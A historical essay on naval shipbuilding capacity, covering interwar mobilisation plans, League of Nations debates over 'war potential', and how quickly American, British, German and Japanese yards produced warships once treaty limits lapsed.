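Past experience also influenced the committees in smaller ways. The Supply Board set up a separate sub-committee for gauges, the instruments that check whether a part is the right size, because gauges had caused trouble early in the First World War. It grouped tanks with aircraft and lorries, although tanks turned out to be one of the hardest weapons to produce.

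### The American plans and M-Day

American planners built their schedules around M-Day, the day mobilisation would start. Factories would then switch to war work, and deliveries would follow at set intervals. The method suited an army that expected to call up its men on a known date. It required planners to know beforehand which factory would make what and roughly how much the armed services would need.

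The Munitions Board had trouble with the quantities from the beginning. It asked the Joint Board, the senior army and navy officers who drew up war plans, which war to prepare for, but there is no record of a satisfactory reply. The Munitions Board could estimate what a shipyard or gun shop might produce, but not whether that would be enough.

After a reorganisation in 1931, the Board concentrated on surveying factories. Army and navy officers in the field collected information from firms and studied how far each could expand. They reserved most of the plants for one service or the other and matched each plant to particular items. At its largest the survey covered some 20,000 firms. It gave the navy a directory of possible suppliers beyond the few private yards that still built warships, but the usefulness of the reservations depended on accurate guesses about what each service would order.

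The navy's purchasing bureau objected to the mobilisation plan almost from the start, arguing in July 1935 that it would replace competitive bidding with allocation at the outbreak of war, when there would already be enough confusion. By 1940 the number of reserved firms had fallen to about 10,000. The navy's building programme then needed more suppliers than the planners had set aside for it, while some plants reserved for the army stood partly idle. In June 1941 the navy persuaded the Board to abandon the reservations because they were slowing shipbuilding.

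The navy had also assigned far fewer people to this planning than the army. In December 1941 the navy's material division had 155 officers and civilians, while the War Department's planning branch had about 1,250. The navy needed most of its line officers at sea, and many of them believed that spending too much time on supply would hurt their chances of becoming admirals. A larger staff might not have helped, since the army's had backed the reservations that failed.

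Britain kept a similar register of firms, known as List 392, from January 1934. A wartime review found that the list's analysis of industry had been incomplete when war broke out, but officials kept using it to place orders until the end of 1942. A rough directory seems to have been more useful than a detailed assignment of factories, because officials could depart from it.

The American plan of 1939 set out how to start war production as quickly as possible under civilian control. Its timing depended on M-Day, which never came as the planners had imagined it. President Roosevelt proclaimed a limited national emergency on 8 September 1939. In June 1940 Congress allowed the navy to negotiate contracts for ships and to pay for new plant. Several civilian agencies came and went before the War Production Board, set up on 16 January 1942, adopted much of the 1939 plan. Any estimate of American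 breakout time from the period depends heavily on which of these dates counts as the decision, because the first and last are 28 months apart.

### Estimating a rival's yards

A planner looking at another country's yards had less information and also had to guess what its government intended. The Admiralty's view of Germany shows how much this could change an estimate. In late 1935 a defence committee reviewing naval needs planned for little more than a war against Japan, partly because a large German fleet did not seem close. Within a year the Admiralty expected that in a few years the German navy would be too strong for Britain to guard home waters and defend Singapore at the same time. It wanted 20 capital ships by 1942 instead of 15, and 15 aircraft carriers instead of 8. By 1938 the figure for carriers had risen to 31.

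Most of the change in the Admiralty's forecast came from its view of how Germany would use its slips, since their number had not grown much in a year. The forecast for 1942 is hard to check, because Germany stopped work on its newest battleships soon after war began in 1939.

Four Japanese yards had built battleships before the naval holiday: the navy's own at Kure and Yokosuka, Mitsubishi's at Nagasaki and Kawasaki's at Kobe. Any foreign naval attaché could list them, and the list was a fair guide to how many battleships Japan could start at about the same time, since it laid down four between 1937 and 1940.

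Western navies underestimated the size of Japan's new battleships, whose hulls Japan hid behind screens. They suspected ships of a little over 40,000 tons with 16-inch guns, and in June 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised their own treaty limit to 45,000 tons in response. Yamato and Musashi displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, which American intelligence did not establish until late in the war. The tonnage estimate was about a third too low. It was based on the ships other navies were building, but Japan had deepened a dock at Kure and strengthened the slip at Nagasaki for larger ships.

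Counting yards also did not show where work might be held up. Japan made the turrets for both ships at Kure, and the navy had to build a special transport, Kashino, to carry guns and turret parts to Nagasaki, which could not complete a battleship on its own.

### Chinese shipyards today

Analysts face the same measuring problem with China, which builds more than half of the world's merchant tonnage. Cianci's *The Influence of Crisis and Subsidies Upon the History of American Seapower* gives average yearly orders of 1,573 ocean-going merchant ships for Chinese yards and four for American ones, yet it puts the battle fleets in late 2024 at 234 Chinese and 219 American ships. An American naval intelligence slide that circulated in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23 million tons a year and that of the United States at less than 100,000. Some analysts use such figures to measure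 how fast China could replace warships in a long war, because several large Chinese yards build warships and merchant ships on the same site, and merchant orders help to pay for the docks, cranes and workers that naval construction uses. Others answer that most of the tonnage consists of bulk carriers, tankers and container ships, and that a destroyer also needs gas turbines, radars and missile launchers that merchant yards do not make. The usable capacity is probably much greater for transports and repairs than for destroyers. A better estimate would need the output of those naval components and the number of workers trained to install them, and China publishes neither.

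## Attempts to count industrial capacity in disarmament talks

Naval planners estimated industrial capacity for their own governments, and in the 1920s France tried to bring it into international agreements. French delegates at the League of Nations argued that comparing armaments meant little without considering each country's population, industry, transport and mobilisation time. They called these factors war potential.

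### What France meant by war potential

The French delegates took their instructions from the Conseil supérieur de la défense nationale, a defence council that drew on several ministries and relied heavily on soldiers. *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930* (Chirouf, 1988) quotes the definition of war potential that the council gave them in 1926. It listed a country's human resources, including workers of both sexes and all ages, its material and financial resources, and its geography. It also listed "intellectual resources", meaning the traditions and mentality of the population and the schooling of its young people. Lieutenant-Colonel Requin, a regular French delegate at Geneva, warned against confusing war potential with a country's military power at a particular moment.

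The council accepted that no treaty could limit most of these things. It made an exception for the aircraft and chemical industries, because a government could quickly turn them to making weapons, and suggested some form of international supervision to stop any one state from dominating them. According to Chirouf, the council did not include shipbuilding in this exception.

Many foreigners thought France's large army looked militaristic beside the small forces that the Treaty of Versailles had left Germany. French officials replied in 1925 that Germany had more people and much larger steel and chemical industries. They argued that France would end up weaker if both countries reduced only their "visible" armaments.

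The council also hoped to use the argument to get promises of help. Article 16 of the League Covenant provided for coercive measures against a member that went to war in breach of its obligations. Since the League could not reduce an aggressor's population or coalfields, the French wanted its members to compensate by arranging help for the victim in advance.

The French case included transport partly because of the navy. France expected to bring troops and supplies from its African colonies in a war, and its delegates said only the navy could ensure they arrived. The delegates therefore refused to discuss naval limits separately from limits on armies and air forces, a principle they called the interdependence of forces.

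### Actual and potential strength

The League considered counting industry before France pressed the point in the Preparatory Commission. In 1922 its Assembly discussed a statistical survey of members' armaments. The League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) records that the Assembly wanted the survey to cover each state's "full military strength". It divided this into actual strength, meaning peacetime armaments and defence spending, and potential strength, chiefly industrial and economic power, whose importance the last war had proved. The Assembly limited the survey to actual strength for the time being.

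Even counting peacetime forces was difficult. By August 1923 only 24 governments had answered the League's questions about them. These governments' military budgets were hard to compare because some gave gross figures and others net, and they treated pensions, colonial troops and remaining war costs differently. A count of industrial strength would have needed similar figures for whole economies and a rule for converting steel output or railway mileage into military strength.

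### The Preparatory Commission

In December 1925 the League's Council set up a Preparatory Commission to prepare for a general disarmament conference. It included the members of the Council and several other League states. The Council also invited Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union, and only the Soviet Union declined. The Commission worked from a questionnaire, *List of questions to be examined by the Preparatory Commission* (1925), which the Council adopted on 12 December following a report by Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister.

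Several of the questions concerned potential military strength. One was whether a treaty could limit a country's whole strength in war or only the forces it kept in peacetime. Another was how a scale of permitted armaments might allow for population, resources, railways and the time each state needed to turn its peacetime armaments into wartime ones. A third was whether merchant fleets had a military value that could be counted in an estimate of naval strength.

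The Commission first met on 18 May 1926. Within a week the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, had persuaded it to include potential in its plan of work, with support from Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy. *Disarmament No Nearer* (1926), in the New Zealand Times, gives the account of a Daily Express correspondent who was hostile to the French. He saw the vote as part of a plot to hinder disarmament and expected the Americans to stay away from the final conference, though their delegation was still taking part in the talks that September.

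Lord Cecil, the British delegate, described a more limited French success. According to Hansard, he told the House of Lords on 9 June that the Commission had decided to limit only peacetime armaments. The Commission's report stated that limiting a country's "ultimate war strength" was not practicable at present, but that a treaty could limit forces permanently maintained in peacetime or ready for use without mobilisation. A country's potential would count only when the conference decided how large a peacetime force it could keep. Lord Parmoor, who had opened the debate, found these two positions somewhat inconsistent and asked Cecil how they could lead to a single result.

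### The case for and against counting potential

A simple calculation shows why the two sides disagreed. Suppose a country starts a war with *F* soldiers and can train and equip *r* more each month. After *t* months its strength is:

*F + rt*

The French complained that equal limits on standing forces favour the stronger industrial power. In a hypothetical case, two countries accept equal peacetime armies of 300,000. The first can add 50,000 soldiers a month, and the second, which has more people and factories, can add 150,000. After a year the first has 900,000 soldiers and the second 2.1 million.

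The first country might ask for a larger peacetime army to make up the difference. To stay level with its neighbour until month *t*, it would need 100,000 × *t* extra soldiers, which is 300,000 for three months and 1.2 million for a year. The negotiators would have no economic basis for choosing the date, and they would also have to agree on both values of *r*. National planners had trouble estimating such rates even for their own industries, with full access to the firms.

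Cecil made broadly this objection. He called the discussion of war potential one of the "most fruitless" he knew, because it led to examining all of a country's material and moral resources. He said that an agreement could not reduce those resources but could reduce the army ready to cross a frontier. In terms of the formula, he wanted to limit *F* and thought the first days of a war mattered most. He expected each government to judge its needs mainly by its neighbour's armaments.

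He also fairly presented the French argument that a strong nation caught off guard would probably recover, while a weak one might be overrun before its resources or allies could help. This is a good reason for allowing a weak state a larger standing force. It supported France's case less than a small country's, because in 1926 France had one of the largest armies in the world and Germany was limited to 100,000 men.

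Time magazine made fun of the military committee in 1926, reporting that its French members had classed birth rates and agricultural machinery as armaments, while the Dutch had suggested fogs and pigs and the Swedes favourable ocean currents. The French examples follow from the French definition of armaments, since a low birth rate meant fewer conscripts twenty years later and a factory that made tractors could make other vehicles.

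Cecil thought navies were easier, since anyone comparing two fleets could count the ships and guns. He was largely right about battleships, because *r* was zero for about the first three years of a war. But *r* was not zero for small escorts and converted merchant ships, and in the next year's quarrel over cruisers and fast liners, Britain and the United States disagreed about what to count.

Britain and the United States also had an interest in leaving industrial potential out. If the Commission had given smaller fleets to countries with more industry, Britain's shipyards and America's factories would have counted against them.

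### The experts' reports

The Commission sent the technical questions to two groups of experts, Sub-Commission A for military, naval and air matters and Sub-Commission B for economic ones. By the end of October 1926 the press was reporting that the experts had accepted the French view that a comparison should take account of manpower and industrial resources, and that Britain and the United States contested it. The cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) gives this only as hearsay. If it was accurate, the French had persuaded the experts, but the experts had no power to settle the matter. Sir Austen Chamberlain explained in Hansard (1927) that the sub-commissions were to consider only the technical side, and that only the Preparatory Commission would make proposals.

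According to *Disarmament*, a press cable of 30 November 1926, the experts wanted to prohibit chemical warfare but admitted that dye works could quickly become poison-gas plants. They also thought it impossible to restrict the production of poisonous gases that industry used for other purposes. These views were a serious setback for the French defence council, which had picked out chemicals as one of the two industries that a treaty could control. The experts also rejected limits on military budgets as a practical basis for disarmament. They preferred a permanent League body that would study each country's statistics and check whether it was keeping to the convention.

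American officials distrusted the French for reasons beyond the question of industrial potential. In July the Commission had backed the French on the interdependence of forces, although the Americans wanted to deal with navies separately. That September Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, telegraphed Washington that the French were "striving to regain position of leadership". He wrote that Paul-Boncour was calling for an early conference and filling the newspapers with claims that other countries were obstructing the work. Gibson left any mention of blame out of his own speech to avoid provoking a quarrel.

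### What survived in the 1930 draft

The Commission finished its work in December 1930. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) left the permitted size of each country's forces blank for the conference to fill in. It has no article that limits industrial capacity or requires states to report it, and no scale for adjusting armaments to potential. It does have separate articles on merchant ships and civilian aircraft.

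| Latent capacity | What the draft limited | What each state had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | Peacetime preparations for guns, except decks stiffened for guns of up to 6.1 inches | Name and tonnage of each ship with a stiffened deck |
| Civil aircraft | Preparations for arming them, and official requirements for military features | Number, total horsepower and public spending on civil aviation |
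| Trained reserves | Length of compulsory service | Number of reservists serving and days served |
| Chemical works | Nothing; states promised only not to use gas in war, subject to reciprocity | Nothing |
| Shipyards, steelworks and engineering plants | Nothing | Nothing |

The draft required governments to report strengthened merchant ships, whereas the Washington treaty had allowed stiffened decks without requiring their declaration. Other governments could have used these reports to estimate how many armed merchant cruisers a country might put to sea. Japan entered a reservation to the article on stiffening. The draft also exempted transports and other naval auxiliaries from the tonnage limits if they were slow, unarmoured and lightly armed, so a navy could take over many merchant ships without counting them towards its limits.

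The provisions on civil aviation came closest to what the French council had wanted. Governments would have promised to encourage agreements between airlines of different countries and not to subsidise airlines set up mainly for military purposes. But the numerical limits covered only military aircraft in service or in immediate reserve, so a state could have built as many airliners as it liked.

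The draft used mobilisation only to decide which forces counted as military. Police forces, customs officers and forest guards counted if a government could use them as soldiers without mobilising, which the draft defined as the passage from "a peace-time footing to a war-time footing". It took no account of how long mobilisation would take, so it would have treated two countries with equal forces as equal even if one could double its army in a month and the other needed a year.

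The draft counted men by adding up all the days of duty in a year and dividing by the number of days in the year. A soldier who served all year counted as one man. A trained reservist called up for twenty days counted as 20 ÷ 365, or about 0.05 of a man, and one who was not called up counted as nothing.

One article let a state lengthen its compulsory service beyond the agreed limit if falling births would otherwise leave its army below its permitted size. This suited France, which had long worried about its low birth rate.

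A proposal to limit army weapons directly had failed on a tied vote of nine to nine, with seven abstentions, so the Commission proposed to limit spending on them instead, against its experts' earlier advice. A spending limit would have affected a private factory only when the state bought weapons from it. The draft convention would also have let any government suspend most of its obligations if it judged that a change of circumstances threatened its security, provided it told the others at once. The conference to complete the convention opened in 1932. Germany left in October 1933, and the states never adopted the convention.

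### Whether France was shielding its own forces

Chirouf argues that French soldiers and officials designed their whole approach to disarmament to protect French forces from cuts. On war potential, he says, they wanted to make Germany look stronger than its small army suggested and to strengthen France's claim to foreign help. Some of his best evidence is the council's 1926 instructions for the Commission, which told delegates that France's principal aim in the talks should be "to obtain supplementary security guarantees".

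France's position on reserves also supports him. Conscription had given France about five million trained reservists. Trained men are war potential by any definition, including the council's, but France refused to limit them. Paul-Boncour argued that the reserves left by the war would disappear in fifteen to seventeen years, that limits would be hard to supervise, and that limits on weapons would reduce what reservists could do. Chirouf answers that conscription would keep producing reservists, and that a treaty could have capped the number of men conscripted each year. In 1928 Britain agreed to leave trained reserves out in return for French acceptance of limits on certain categories of warship. France wanted other governments to take account of Germany's factories but kept its own largest reserve of strength outside the limits.

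The argument was self-interested, but Germany did have the larger population and heavier industry, and its rearmament in the 1930s showed how quickly it could use them. The council had also proposed international supervision of two industries, which suggests that the government was not only trying to prevent agreement, although German firms were the obvious target. French politicians may have been more flexible than the council. A French delegate later told the Commission that his delegation had refused to give way on reserves even though its head wanted to make every concession that would speed up the work.

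The documents fit the view that France was bargaining about as well as the view that it was trying to avoid limits on its forces. The council judged in 1926 that France's existing guarantees, including the Locarno agreements of the year before, were too imprecise and untried to justify a binding limit. It might have accepted one in return for firmer guarantees. France had sought an alliance with Britain and the United States since the war without getting it, so neither government ever tested whether an alliance would have led France to accept a limit.

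## What shipyards delivered once the limits fell away

The best measure of shipyards' value to a navy is what they built when governments stopped holding back. In 1917 and 1918 the Allies tried to build cargo ships and escorts faster than German submarines could sink them. From 1935 the naval powers abandoned or exceeded the treaty limits. The table lists the main programmes of both periods.

| Programme | Decision | First ship in service | Months | Output |
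|---|---|---|---|---|
| US destroyers, Wickes class | August 1916 | April 1918 | 20 | 38 by the Armistice |
| British National Shipyards | Summer 1917 | Autumn 1918 | about 14 | 1 by the Armistice |
| Hog Island cargo ships | September 1917 | December 1918 | 15 | None by the Armistice, 122 by January 1921 |
| Ford's Eagle boats | January 1918 | October 1918 | 9 | 3 by the Armistice, 60 by November 1919 |
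| Japanese battleships | December 1934 | December 1941 | 84 | 2 by August 1942 |
| German submarines | February 1935 | June 1935 | 4 | 14 by the end of 1935, 57 by September 1939 |
| British battleships | July 1936 | December 1940 | 53 | 5 by August 1942 |
| US destroyers from 1940 | July 1940 | October 1941 | 15 | 415 in all |
| US destroyer escorts | August 1941 | January 1943 | 17 | More than 300 by January 1944 |

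*The decision is the authorisation, contract or order that began the programme or, for Japan, its notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. Months run from calendar month to calendar month.*

### The emergency programmes of 1917 and 1918

Hog Island, whose first cargo ship came a month too late for the war, was one of three big yards that private firms built for the Emergency Fleet Corporation, the government company in charge of merchant shipbuilding. In 1917 the corporation got ships more quickly by requisitioning all 431 steel merchant ships then under construction in American yards, about 3 million deadweight tons, according to Doerry and Koenig. Most of the steel ships it received before the Armistice came from yards that were already building ships.

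The U.S. Navy took a bigger risk with Ford, a car company that had never built a ship. The Navy's usual yards were full, so in January 1918 it ordered 100 steel patrol vessels, called Eagle boats, from the company. *Navy-After-Next Contingency Producible Corvette* (McCarton and Garzke, 2004), a historical study written for the U.S. Navy, describes how the designers simplified the hull for inexperienced workers, using straight lines and flat plates almost everywhere. Ford promised the first boat by mid-July and at least 56 by mid-October. It built a plant on the River Rouge near Detroit in under five months, at government expense, and laid the first keel on 7 May.

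By the Armistice the Navy had three Eagle boats in commission, or only one according to a Ford biography that the study quotes. Ford had planned a moving assembly line like the Model T's, but the hulls were too large and the work too varied, so Ford divided the building into fixed stations. Men on ladders could not bolt the plates together tightly enough before riveting them, and the first boats leaked. On average a boat spent four months on the line and nearly five more fitting out, because only a few men at a time could work in the cramped interior. Fitting out did not get faster as Ford built more boats, although mass production should have made it faster.

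The Navy did better with destroyers, where it kept an existing design and relied mostly on yards that had built the type before. A Navy board had proposed a slower, simpler destroyer that new yards could build, but the Navy's design bureaus objected that those yards would need time to enlarge their plant and train men. In July 1917 the bureaus estimated that repeating the current design would produce 40 to 50 ships by January 1919. McCarton and Garzke count 51 by that date. The 38 in service at the Armistice had taken an average of just under ten months each to build.

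To find some of the men and berths, the yards had largely halted work on battleships and cruisers by the end of July 1917. Only two of the nine battleships under construction reached the fleet during the war. Building in haste also led to defects. The captain of the destroyer Little reported leaky seams and loose rivets, and by 1929 one make of boiler had deteriorated so badly that the Navy scrapped all sixty ships that had it.

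A new yard could build destroyers well if experienced people ran it. Bethlehem Shipbuilding broke ground for one at Squantum, Massachusetts, in October 1917, staffed it from its established yard in nearby Quincy, and supplied parts from its other works. Squantum laid its first keel in April 1918 and averaged 9.4 months a ship, faster than most of the old yards. It had still delivered nothing by the Armistice, thirteen months after work on the site began.

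Britain had a similar experience on the Severn and the Wye. In 1917 the government decided to build three National Shipyards, at Chepstow, Beachley and Portbury, with 41 berths between them. Inland factories would make the parts of standard cargo ships, and workers at the new yards would assemble them. The first launches were due in October 1918. The only ship launched before the Armistice, War Forest, came from an existing works beside the Chepstow site. The government had taken over that works a month before the launch. None of the prefabricated ships was ready. The government had spent £6.1 million at Chepstow and Beachley, and more than 6,000 skilled workers had moved there from the Tyne, the Clyde and other districts whose own yards could have used them. Chepstow eventually launched eight ships in 1920.

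### Germany's submarines

The Anglo-German agreement of 18 June 1935 allowed Germany to have submarines again, up to 45 per cent of the British Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. U-1 entered service at Kiel eleven days later, and thirteen more boats had joined it by the end of the year.

Germany had been preparing since 1922, when several of its shipbuilders set up a design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. The office designed submarines for other navies, which kept German engineers in practice and let them test their ideas at foreign expense. A boat it designed for Finland, launched in 1933, was the prototype for U-1. From 1933 the German navy also trained submarine crews at a school in Kiel, under the pretence of teaching anti-submarine defence, and it stockpiled engines and hull parts so that yards could assemble the first boats quickly.

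This breakout came eleven days after the agreement, four and a half months after U-1's keel was laid in February, and thirteen years after the office in The Hague opened. Germany told Britain in April that it was building twelve submarines, so the British had about two months' official warning of the first.

The boats were small, however. U-1 displaced about 250 tons, had three torpedo tubes and lacked the range for the Atlantic. The navy used most boats of U-1's class for training. The first of the larger Type VII boats, which did much of the later fighting in the Atlantic, entered service in the summer of 1936. In September 1939, when war began, Germany had 57 submarines, fewer than half of which could operate far out at sea. Stored parts had given Germany a training flotilla four years earlier than it would otherwise have had one, but building a useful force still took those four years.

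Stockpiled parts could save much less time on a battleship. Blohm & Voss laid the keel of Bismarck at Hamburg in July 1936, and the ship entered service in August 1940.

### Japan and Britain after 1936

Japan laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed, and commissioned it in December 1941. It laid down the fleet carrier Shokaku in December 1937 and commissioned it in August 1941.

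The Japanese navy got carriers sooner from the auxiliaries and liners that it had designed for conversion. During 1940 the Yokosuka yard turned a submarine support ship into the light carrier Zuiho in about a year. In February 1941 the navy bought two subsidised liners that were still under construction. They entered service as Junyo and Hiyo in May and July 1942, fifteen and seventeen months after the purchase, and Junyo took part in the attack on the Aleutian Islands that June. Both were slower and less well protected than a purpose-built fleet carrier. Even so, this was one of the most successful uses of latent capacity in the period, and it depended on the navy having influenced the ships' design before construction began.

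Japan used little of its other shipbuilding capacity for escorts. It went to war with four modern ships suited to ocean escort and did not build such ships in quantity until 1943 and 1944, when American submarines were already sinking its merchant fleet.

Britain's King George V, begun in January 1937, entered service in December 1940, and the other four ships of the class followed by August 1942. Britain therefore went to war in September 1939 with no new battleships in service. Dido, the first of a light cruiser class, took from October 1937 to September 1940 to build. Shortages of armour, gun mountings and skilled men, rather than of berths, held the programme back.

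Bismarck and Yamato each took 49 months from keel laying to commissioning, and King George V took 47. Britain led in merchant shipbuilding, but it completed its first new battleship only slightly faster than Germany and Japan completed these two. The comparison is rough because Yamato was by far the largest of the three.

### The American programme from 1938

Congress raised the authorised size of the U.S. fleet by about 20 per cent in 1938. In 1940 it added another 11 per cent and then, in July, after the fall of France, 70 per cent more. These figures come from the Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*, which lists 1,058 ships in commission in July 1940 and more than 10,000 by mid-1945, excluding small landing craft.

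The Fletcher class, a better destroyer, was nearly ready for production in the summer of 1940, but the Navy again repeated a type it was already building, ordering twelve more with slight improvements so that the yards would not have to wait. Ten of the twelve went to yards already building that type. The first keels went down in September 1940, and by the attack on Pearl Harbor fourteen yards had started 89 destroyers of the old and new types. McCarton and Garzke calculate that the 415 destroyers of the whole programme took an average of 11.5 months each, a figure that stayed fairly steady through the war.

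Destroyer escorts were slower, cheaper ships for protecting convoys, and the Navy designed them for yards with less experience. President Roosevelt authorised the first fifty for Britain in August 1941, and the Navy soon ordered more than a thousand. The first class was meant to have eight diesels per ship and make 24 knots, but diesels were scarce, so each ship got four and made about 19. Reduction gears were also scarce, so General Electric designed an electric drive that needed none, and Bethlehem lengthened the hull to fit it.

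Roosevelt then gave landing craft priority over escorts because the Allies hoped to land in France in September 1942. Yards had laid only eighteen escort keels when the change came in April, and they laid none in May. The escorts regained top priority in November. Two were in service by the end of January 1943, almost a year after the first keel was laid. Fewer than forty were ready by mid-June, so they did little in the convoy battles of that spring. By late 1943 the Allies controlled the Atlantic routes, and the Navy cancelled more than 400 of the escorts.

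### What merchant yards built well

The most useful escort that merchant yards built before 1942 was the British Flower-class corvette. Smith's Dock, a Middlesbrough builder, based it on one of its own whale catchers, which already had to be manoeuvrable and seaworthy. The corvette had a reciprocating engine and a hull that small merchant yards could build by their normal methods. The Admiralty ordered the first in July 1939, and Gladiolus, from Smith's Dock, entered service in April 1940, less than nine months later. The corvettes rolled badly, and at 16 knots they were slightly slower than a surfaced Type VII submarine, but they were available in numbers when Britain had few other escorts to send across the Atlantic.

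The River-class frigate, a larger British escort, kept the reciprocating engine but had two. The U.S. Maritime Commission, which ran American merchant shipbuilding, adapted the design to merchant standards in 1943 as the Tacoma class and divided 96 ships among ten yards. McCarton and Garzke give the results by region.

| Yards | Ships | Average months from keel to commissioning |
|---|---|---|
| Three on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts | 51 | 7.4 |
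| Seven on the Great Lakes | 45 | 14.4 |

A good part of the gap was due to geography. The frigates were too long for the canal locks leading to the St Lawrence, so crews took them down the Mississippi without masts and with pontoons to reduce their draught. Some then waited months for final outfitting on the Gulf coast. The lake yards also damaged bearings by aligning the engines cold. The Navy considered the frigates structurally weaker than destroyer escorts, though they could steam much further. They appeared late in 1943, after the worst of the submarine war.

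Landing ships suited merchant and even bridge-building firms better still, because they were slow, boxy and lightly armed. American yards built 1,051 LSTs, the large type that could land tanks on a beach. Five builders on the Ohio and Illinois rivers built 670 of them. The time to build one fell to about four months in 1943 and two by the end of the war.

Escort carriers drew the most on merchant shipbuilding, since the first were cargo ships with a flight deck added. The U.S. Navy acquired the freighter Mormacmail in March 1941 and commissioned it 88 days later, in June, as the carrier Long Island. Kaiser, which built emergency cargo ships, then built fifty Casablanca-class escort carriers at Vancouver, Washington. The first entered service in July 1943 and the last a year later. Kaiser based the hull on a merchant transport and used reciprocating engines, which avoided the shortage of turbines.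 These carriers made only 19 knots, but that was fast enough to accompany a convoy.

Destroyers, cruisers, battleships and fleet carriers came overwhelmingly from yards that specialised in warships or from new yards equipped to build them. Most submarines did too. The exception was Manitowoc, a Wisconsin yard known for freighters and car ferries, which built 28 submarines for the U.S. Navy. Submarines were among the most complicated warships afloat, but Manitowoc learned to build them with plans and help from Electric Boat, the country's leading private submarine builder, though the first took about seventeen months.

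### From authorisation to useful strength

The first ship of a programme is seldom enough to matter, so the relevant lag runs until a navy has a useful force. In the table, a useful force means a hundred escorts (enough for a dozen convoys with eight each), four cruisers or two battleships. Other thresholds would change the last row.

| Months after authorisation | Destroyer escort | Light cruiser, Atlanta class | Battleship, Iowa class |
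|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | August 1941 | May 1938 | May 1938 |
| First keel | 6 | 23 | 25 |
| First ship in service | 17 | 43 | 57 |
| Useful strength | between 22 and 29 | 45 | 60 |

*The escort range reflects fewer than 40 ships in mid-June 1943 and more than 300 in January 1944.*

A planner might estimate the last row by adding three things: the months before the first keel (*P*), the months to build one ship (*B*), and the time for the rest to arrive at a steady monthly rate *r*:

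*Months to N ships = P + B + (N − 1)/r*

The escort programme delivered about 300 ships in the year after its first delivery, or 25 a month. For a hundred ships, the formula gives 6 + 11 + 99/25, about 21 months, or May 1943, but the Navy had fewer than forty in mid-June. The estimate was too optimistic because it assumed a steady rate, while the seventeen yards joined the programme at different times and each began slowly.

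The cruiser and battleship dates include nearly two years of peacetime design, budgets and contracts before the keels were laid. A government in a hurry could have cut much of that, but it could not have cut as much from construction, which took about 20 months for the first Atlanta and 32 each for Iowa and New Jersey. New Jersey was nine months early, according to Cianci. Even with a finished design and the turrets already on order, a battleship was still almost three years away.

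McCarton and Garzke found that in both world wars, choosing a simpler escort ship did not shorten the wait for the first one. The Navy had to draw the new design and then find, equip and train the yards, while destroyer builders could just lay another keel. The simpler ships caught up later because yards could build them faster once they had practice.

A commissioned ship was not always ready. Fletcher-class destroyers began to enter service in June 1942, but some lacked the new anti-aircraft guns and others lacked the equipment to aim them. None reached the Pacific until the autumn.

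### How much faster yards became

Yards got faster as they repeated a design, and they sped up more on simple ships than on complicated ones. The next table compares an early and a later ship from each of two yards.

| Class and yard | Ship | Keel laid | Days on the slip | Days fitting out | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher-class destroyers, Federal, New Jersey | Fletcher | October 1941 | 213 | 58 | 271 |
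| | Kidd | October 1942 | 135 | 54 | 189 |
| Casablanca-class escort carriers, Kaiser, Washington State | Casablanca | November 1942 | 153 | 94 | 247 |
| | Munda | March 1944 | 59 | 42 | 101 |

Federal cut its total building time for destroyers by 30 per cent in a year, and nearly all of the saving came while the ships were on the slip. Kaiser cut its total by 59 per cent in sixteen months and also saved time on fitting out at the quay. Kaiser was building fifty identical ships with simple machinery, while destroyer builders kept having to fit new anti-aircraft guns.

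Destroyer escorts laid down before November 1942 took almost 11 months to build on average, and later ones about 6.5. Part of that gain came from the end of the delay over landing craft, so the figures overstate how much the yards had learned.

An outsider who judged a yard's breakout time from its fastest launch would have been badly wrong. In 1918 Mare Island Navy Yard in California launched the destroyer Ward 17 days after laying the keel, by preparing large sections beforehand. The yard's fourteen destroyers in the same programme took 17 months on average. Ford launched one Eagle boat in twelve days by moving almost its entire workforce to it, which delayed the boats on either side.

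### Old yards and new plant

New yards' share of the American surge varied by type of ship. Six long-established yards, three of them government-owned, built all ten battleships that the United States completed between 1941 and 1944. Two yards that the Navy paid to create or transform, Todd's at Seattle and Consolidated Steel's at Orange, Texas, built 84 of the 415 destroyers, or 20 per cent. Orange and three wholly new yards, at Hingham in Massachusetts, Newark in New Jersey and Houston in Texas, built 278 of the 505 destroyer escorts that McCarton and Garzke track, or 55 per cent. Kaiser's new yard built all fifty Casablanca-class carriers.

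Two of the new escort yards belonged to firms that already built warships, Bethlehem at Hingham and Federal at Newark. The Navy supplied $35 million for Hingham and $20 million for Newark, and the companies supplied managers who knew the work. Hingham was among the fastest yards, averaging 5.2 months a ship. Brown Shipbuilding at Houston was a newcomer and averaged 6.3 months, so experience helped but was not essential for a ship this simple.

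"Existing" yards had also changed a great deal. Construction at the government's navy yards cost $590 million between 1938 and 1945, according to the Naval Historical Center. Workers rebuilt old slips at New York and Philadelphia to take the Iowa-class battleships, which weighed more than 32,000 tons at launch. In 1940 and 1941 the Navy also began five building docks for still larger battleships. These docks took 17 to 21 months to finish, compared with three to eight years for earlier ones. The Navy never built those battleships and used the docks for carriers and smaller ships. Philadelphia's civilian workforce rose from 4,500 in 1939 to 47,000 during the war, according to Cianci.

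The Navy paid for about $1.9 billion of plant across all its contractors, including those making aircraft and ammunition. According to a wartime history in the Navy Department Library, $909 million went on separate new installations, $781 million on additions to existing factories and $213 million on machinery and equipment alone. Slightly more than half of the money therefore went on enlarging or re-equipping existing plants. In the First World War, by contrast, four new yards that assembled prefabricated merchant ships took more than two-thirds of the government's spending on shipyard plant, according to an article in the digital archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Those yards delivered most of their ships after the fighting ended.

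A lack of factories for turbines, gears and blowers had delayed ships more than a lack of berths, partly because nobody had foreseen the shortage early enough. In September 1942 Vice Admiral Samuel Robinson, who was in charge of naval procurement, told the Navy's operational chiefs that it was "much simpler to build a shipbuilding way than it is to build a factory". Boston Navy Yard finished a new slip for two destroyers in a year. General Electric's new plant for electric drives, begun in a cornfield in May 1942, was delivering by December, but that was exceptionally quick. It also followed a year in which the shortage had already forced the Navy to redesign its escorts.

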